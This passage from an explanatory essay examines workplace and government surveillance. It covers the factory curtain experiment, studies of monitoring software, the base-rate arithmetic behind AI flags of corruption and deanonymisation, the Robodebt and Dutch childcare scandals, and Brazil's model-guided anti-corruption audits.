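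The sales also helped the companies that made the software. In the two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, they produced about 49% more software than would otherwise be expected, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. These results suggest that a government's demand for surveillance can help pay for better surveillance technology, which companies can then sell abroad. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

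### A curtain in a phone factory

Employers usually watch workers to make them more productive, but watching can also stop workers from using better methods. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied this at a factory in southern China, then the world's second largest maker of mobile phones. Managers could see across each enormous floor. The colour of a worker's hat showed their job, and whiteboards at the end of each assembly line displayed its output.

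Three students took jobs on the production lines without telling their co-workers they were doing research. They found that workers hid useful shortcuts from managers. The official instructions hung in front of every work station, and if a manager saw someone not following them while the line had a problem, the manager would blame that person's method, even if it was solving the problem.

Bernstein went back planning to run an experiment that would make the work even more visible. While preparing it, he had engineers hang a curtain between two lines. A worker told one of two new undercover students that it would be nice to have curtains all the way round, because "we could be so much more productive". Bernstein tested her idea instead.

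The factory had 32 teams, with a day team and a night team on each of 16 similar lines. Bernstein randomly chose two lines, and their four teams worked behind curtains for five months. Defect-free output rose from 216 to 240 units an hour in these teams and fell from 219 to 218 in the other 28. The difference-in-differences estimate is (240 − 216) − (218 − 219) = 25 units an hour, or about 12%. Adjusting for lasting differences between the lines reduces the estimated gain to about 15 to 17 units.

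This result is unlikely to be a case of workers doing better simply because they knew they were in a study. The night teams thought the curtains were there for something the day teams were doing, and their output rose even more. A bigger weakness is that the curtains surrounded only two lines in one factory.

Workers said the improvement came mainly from being able to fix small problems without waiting for permission, try out ideas before having to explain them, and avoid interruptions. Before the curtains went up, a student had seen one line struggle for two hours until the right engineer could approve a repair. Afterwards, workers moved to whichever station had fallen behind, and many learned their neighbours' jobs.

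The workers remained accountable behind the curtains. Managers could no longer see their methods, but the factory still counted each line's output every hour, and people on the same line could still see each other. An AI camera that compares every hand movement with the official instructions would take away the freedom that helped these workers, while software that only counts finished phones would not. Newer members of America's interest-rate committee became similarly cautious once they knew they were on the record.

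### Software that watches workers

Monitoring software does not seem to make employees work better on average. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 groups of people and reported them as correlations.

| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
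| Stress | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the employer's resources | 0.09 |

These relationships are weak. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored workers had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others. But employers often justify monitoring by saying it improves performance and prevents misconduct, and the average results support neither claim.

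Monitoring may work in some cases despite the average results. Siegel and colleagues note that a 2019 meta-analysis had found a positive link between monitoring and performance, and that airline captains in one study saved fuel when the airline monitored their consumption and set them a target. But targets and feedback may also worsen the effects on stress and job satisfaction. Correlations can also mislead if employers start monitoring people because they are performing badly. Monitoring could then improve their work and still show no correlation with performance.

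A randomised trial avoids that problem. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) hired people in an online labour market and sorted them by productivity. They randomly chose which workers to monitor and which to tell how that decision related to their earlier performance. Monitoring had no significant effect on output on average, but workers produced less when monitoring was introduced or ended without this explanation. Similarly, Indian factory workers tolerated unequal pay when they could see the reason for it.

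People may resent an algorithm more than a human supervisor. Emily Zitek of Cornell University and a colleague tested this in experiments. People under algorithmic surveillance felt they had less autonomy, complained more, performed worse and were more inclined to quit, according to *AI surveillance in the workplace linked to employee resistance*, published by the human resources association SHRM. Short experiments may exaggerate this reaction if people get used to the software, or understate it if a permanent job gives them more to lose.

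Much workplace data still goes unread, which has given employees a form of practical obscurity. Scientific American reports that many employers collect it only because they have the technology, and quotes the researcher Daniel Ravid as saying there is "very little evidence" that monitoring by itself raises productivity. A manager who would never read a year of someone's messages could ask an AI system for a summary before deciding whom to dismiss. Studies of older monitoring software may therefore understate both what employers can learn and how cautious employees will become.

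### Why most of the people flagged may be innocent

An organisation that collects too much data for people to read will probably rely on software to identify suspicious people. Suppose a government uses an AI system to look for corruption among 1,000,000 officials, of whom 1% are corrupt. The system flags 90% of the corrupt officials and 5% of the honest ones.

If 10,000 of one million officials are corrupt, a system that flags 90% of corrupt officials and 5% of honest ones would flag 9,000 corrupt officials and 49,500 honest ones. Only about 15% of the 58,500 people flagged would be corrupt. A newspaper that published their names would accuse more than five honest people for every corrupt one.

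The same problem affects attempts to unmask anonymous accounts. When Lermen and colleagues showed how cheaply AI agents can do this, they tested most of their methods on people who were certain to have a match in the data. In practice, many of the people a searcher looks for will not be in the data at all. They therefore worked out how precision (the share of answers that are right) depends on the chance that a match exists:

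precision = (π × r) ÷ (π × r + π × m + (1 − π) × f)

Here π is the share of searches for which a true match exists, and r is the share of those searches in which the system finds it. When a match exists, m is the share of searches in which the system names the wrong person. When no match exists, f is the share in which it names someone. In the corruption example, π is 0.01, r is 0.9 and f is 0.05. There is no equivalent of m, so precision is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15% again.

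Under the formula, the government could make flags more reliable by acting only on the cases where the system's confidence is highest, or by searching only where corruption is already common.

| How the government uses the system | Corrupt officials flagged | Honest officials flagged | Share of those flagged who are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Only its surest cases (catches 20%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 2,000 | 990 | 67% |
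| Same system as in the first row, but where 20% of officials are corrupt | 180,000 | 40,000 | 82% |

Being more selective greatly reduces false accusations, but in this example it also lets 8,000 of the 10,000 corrupt officials go undetected. Lermen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when matching two halves of the same person's Reddit comments. They estimate that if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, an AI system could still find at least 9% of those matches, with 90% of the matches it reported being correct.

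That estimate is less certain than it looks. In a million such searches there would be 100 true matches, and the system would find nine. For 90% of the names it gave to be right, it could name only about one wrong person in the million searches. The test included only 5,000 people with no match, too few to measure an error rate that low. If the true rate were one in 5,000, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no errors in the test, but a million searches would produce about 200 wrong names along with the nine right ones.

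Continuous watching makes false alarms more common because it gives the system more chances to be wrong about the same person. Suppose software checks an honest official every working day and has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging her each time. If the errors are independent, her chance of at least one false alarm over 250 working days is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. But if she has an unusual, innocent habit, such as helping a relative move large sums of money, the system may flag her repeatedly while flagging few of her colleagues.

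A second check helps only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose the government runs another equally accurate system on the 58,500 officials the first one flagged. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, the second will flag 8,100 corrupt officials and 2,475 honest ones, raising the corrupt share of those flagged from 15% to 77%. But if both systems were trained on the same data, they may flag the same honest officials, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than it appears.

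The harm done by a wrong flag depends on how the flag is used. If 15% of flagged officials are corrupt, compared with 1% of all officials, the list is a good way to choose whom to investigate but a very poor basis for dismissing anyone.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Two governments treated weak suspicions as proof. Neither needed a powerful AI system to do so, and the calculations in Australia's scheme were mostly simple division.

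Australian welfare recipients had to report their income every two weeks, because their payments depended on it. From 2015 to 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt compared these reports with tax records, which showed income for the whole year. When the two did not seem to match, the scheme often divided the annual income by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every two weeks.

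Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The scheme would divide her A$13,000 in earnings by the year's 26 fortnights, treat her as having earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits, and demand some of the benefits back. To dispute this, she would have to find payslips that might be several years old. The tax record and her own reports were both accurate, and the mistake came entirely from what the government inferred from them.

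The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people, according to the Australian federal court. It ended the practice in late 2019 and later repaid the money it had collected. The royal commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

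In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013 it used a model that gave each application a risk score, and not having Dutch nationality could raise that score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. The authority also often made parents repay the whole year's benefit, which could mean tens of thousands of euros, over a small mistake such as failing to pay part of their own contribution.

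The risk model was only part of the problem. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they had used the same childminding agency, a decision that required no AI. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The Dutch case shows why having a person check the results is not enough. Officials saw an application's high score but not the reasons for it, so they could not easily tell whether the model had made a mistake. Some probably assumed that a family had done something to earn its score. An official who expects criticism for missing a fraud also has a reason to agree with the software.

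The use of nationality also made some groups more likely than others to face a wrongful investigation. An average error rate can hide this difference. Suppose a system wrongly flags 4% of honest people in a majority that makes up 90% of the population, and 14% of honest people in the remaining minority. Its overall rate is 5% (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14), the same as in the corruption example, but an honest member of the minority is three and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an honest member of the majority.

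Tax lists and salary databases rarely cause this kind of harm. A Norwegian might dislike a neighbour seeing her income, but the figure is usually correct and she can explain it. If software wrongly labels someone a fraud, that person has to prove that no fraud took place, often without knowing why they were suspected.

### Choosing which towns to audit

Brazil's anti-corruption audits are a more promising use for uncertain inferences, because the software would only suggest where auditors should look. The government chose municipalities by lottery, which treated them all alike but sent many auditors to places with little to find.

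Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, trained a model to predict corruption from municipal budgets, which listed hundreds of kinds of spending, revenue, assets and debts. They trained it on the results of nearly 2,000 audits between 2003 and 2012. The model is a series of simple decision trees, with each later tree built to correct the remaining errors. One tree might, for example, divide towns by how much they spend on construction. The researchers tested the model on audit results not used in training.

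In simulations, auditors who used the model to choose municipalities would detect almost twice as many corrupt ones as auditors who visited the same number at random. If the model flagged an honest mayor, auditors would visit for a week or two, but the mayor would not have to repay money or prove anything first.

The lottery probably made the model much better. It chose places at random, so the auditors' findings gave a fair picture of the whole country. If auditors had always gone where they expected trouble, the model would mostly have reproduced their suspicions. A similar problem could arise if the government relied on the model completely, because auditors would never visit the places it rated as low-risk and so would never discover its mistakes there.

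Mayors would also adapt to targeted audits. A lottery keeps every mayor at some risk, but a mayor who learns which budget items attract auditors can hide the theft under other items, as Ecuadorian firms did with their invented costs. The simulation by Ash and colleagues compares how many corrupt places auditors would find, but doesn't estimate how much mayors would steal once they knew about the policy. Targeted audits could therefore deter fewer mayors than a lottery does, even if they catch more.

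Keeping some random audits would reduce both problems, though the government would find somewhat fewer corrupt municipalities. Suppose targeted audits find corruption 48% of the time and random ones 25% of the time. If the government targeted 70 of its 100 audits and chose the other 30 at random, it would expect to find about 41 corrupt municipalities (70 × 0.48 + 30 × 0.25). That is seven fewer than if all 100 were targeted, but 16 more than if all were random. The government could also use the random audits to check each year whether the model still worked.

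Some governments already use software to look for corruption in public purchasing. Brazil's federal auditors have a program called Alice that reads new tender documents and alerts them to suspicious ones. Albania's prime minister announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would take charge of public tenders. Such systems are hard to judge by the number of alerts they produce or tenders officials cancel, because some of those tenders may have been honest.

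Auditors could test the software better by investigating a random sample of the tenders it flagged and a random sample of those it did not, without knowing which were which. If they found corruption in 30% of the first group and 5% of the second, the software would be saving them a great deal of work. If the figures were 10% and 9%, it would be barely better than choosing tenders at random.
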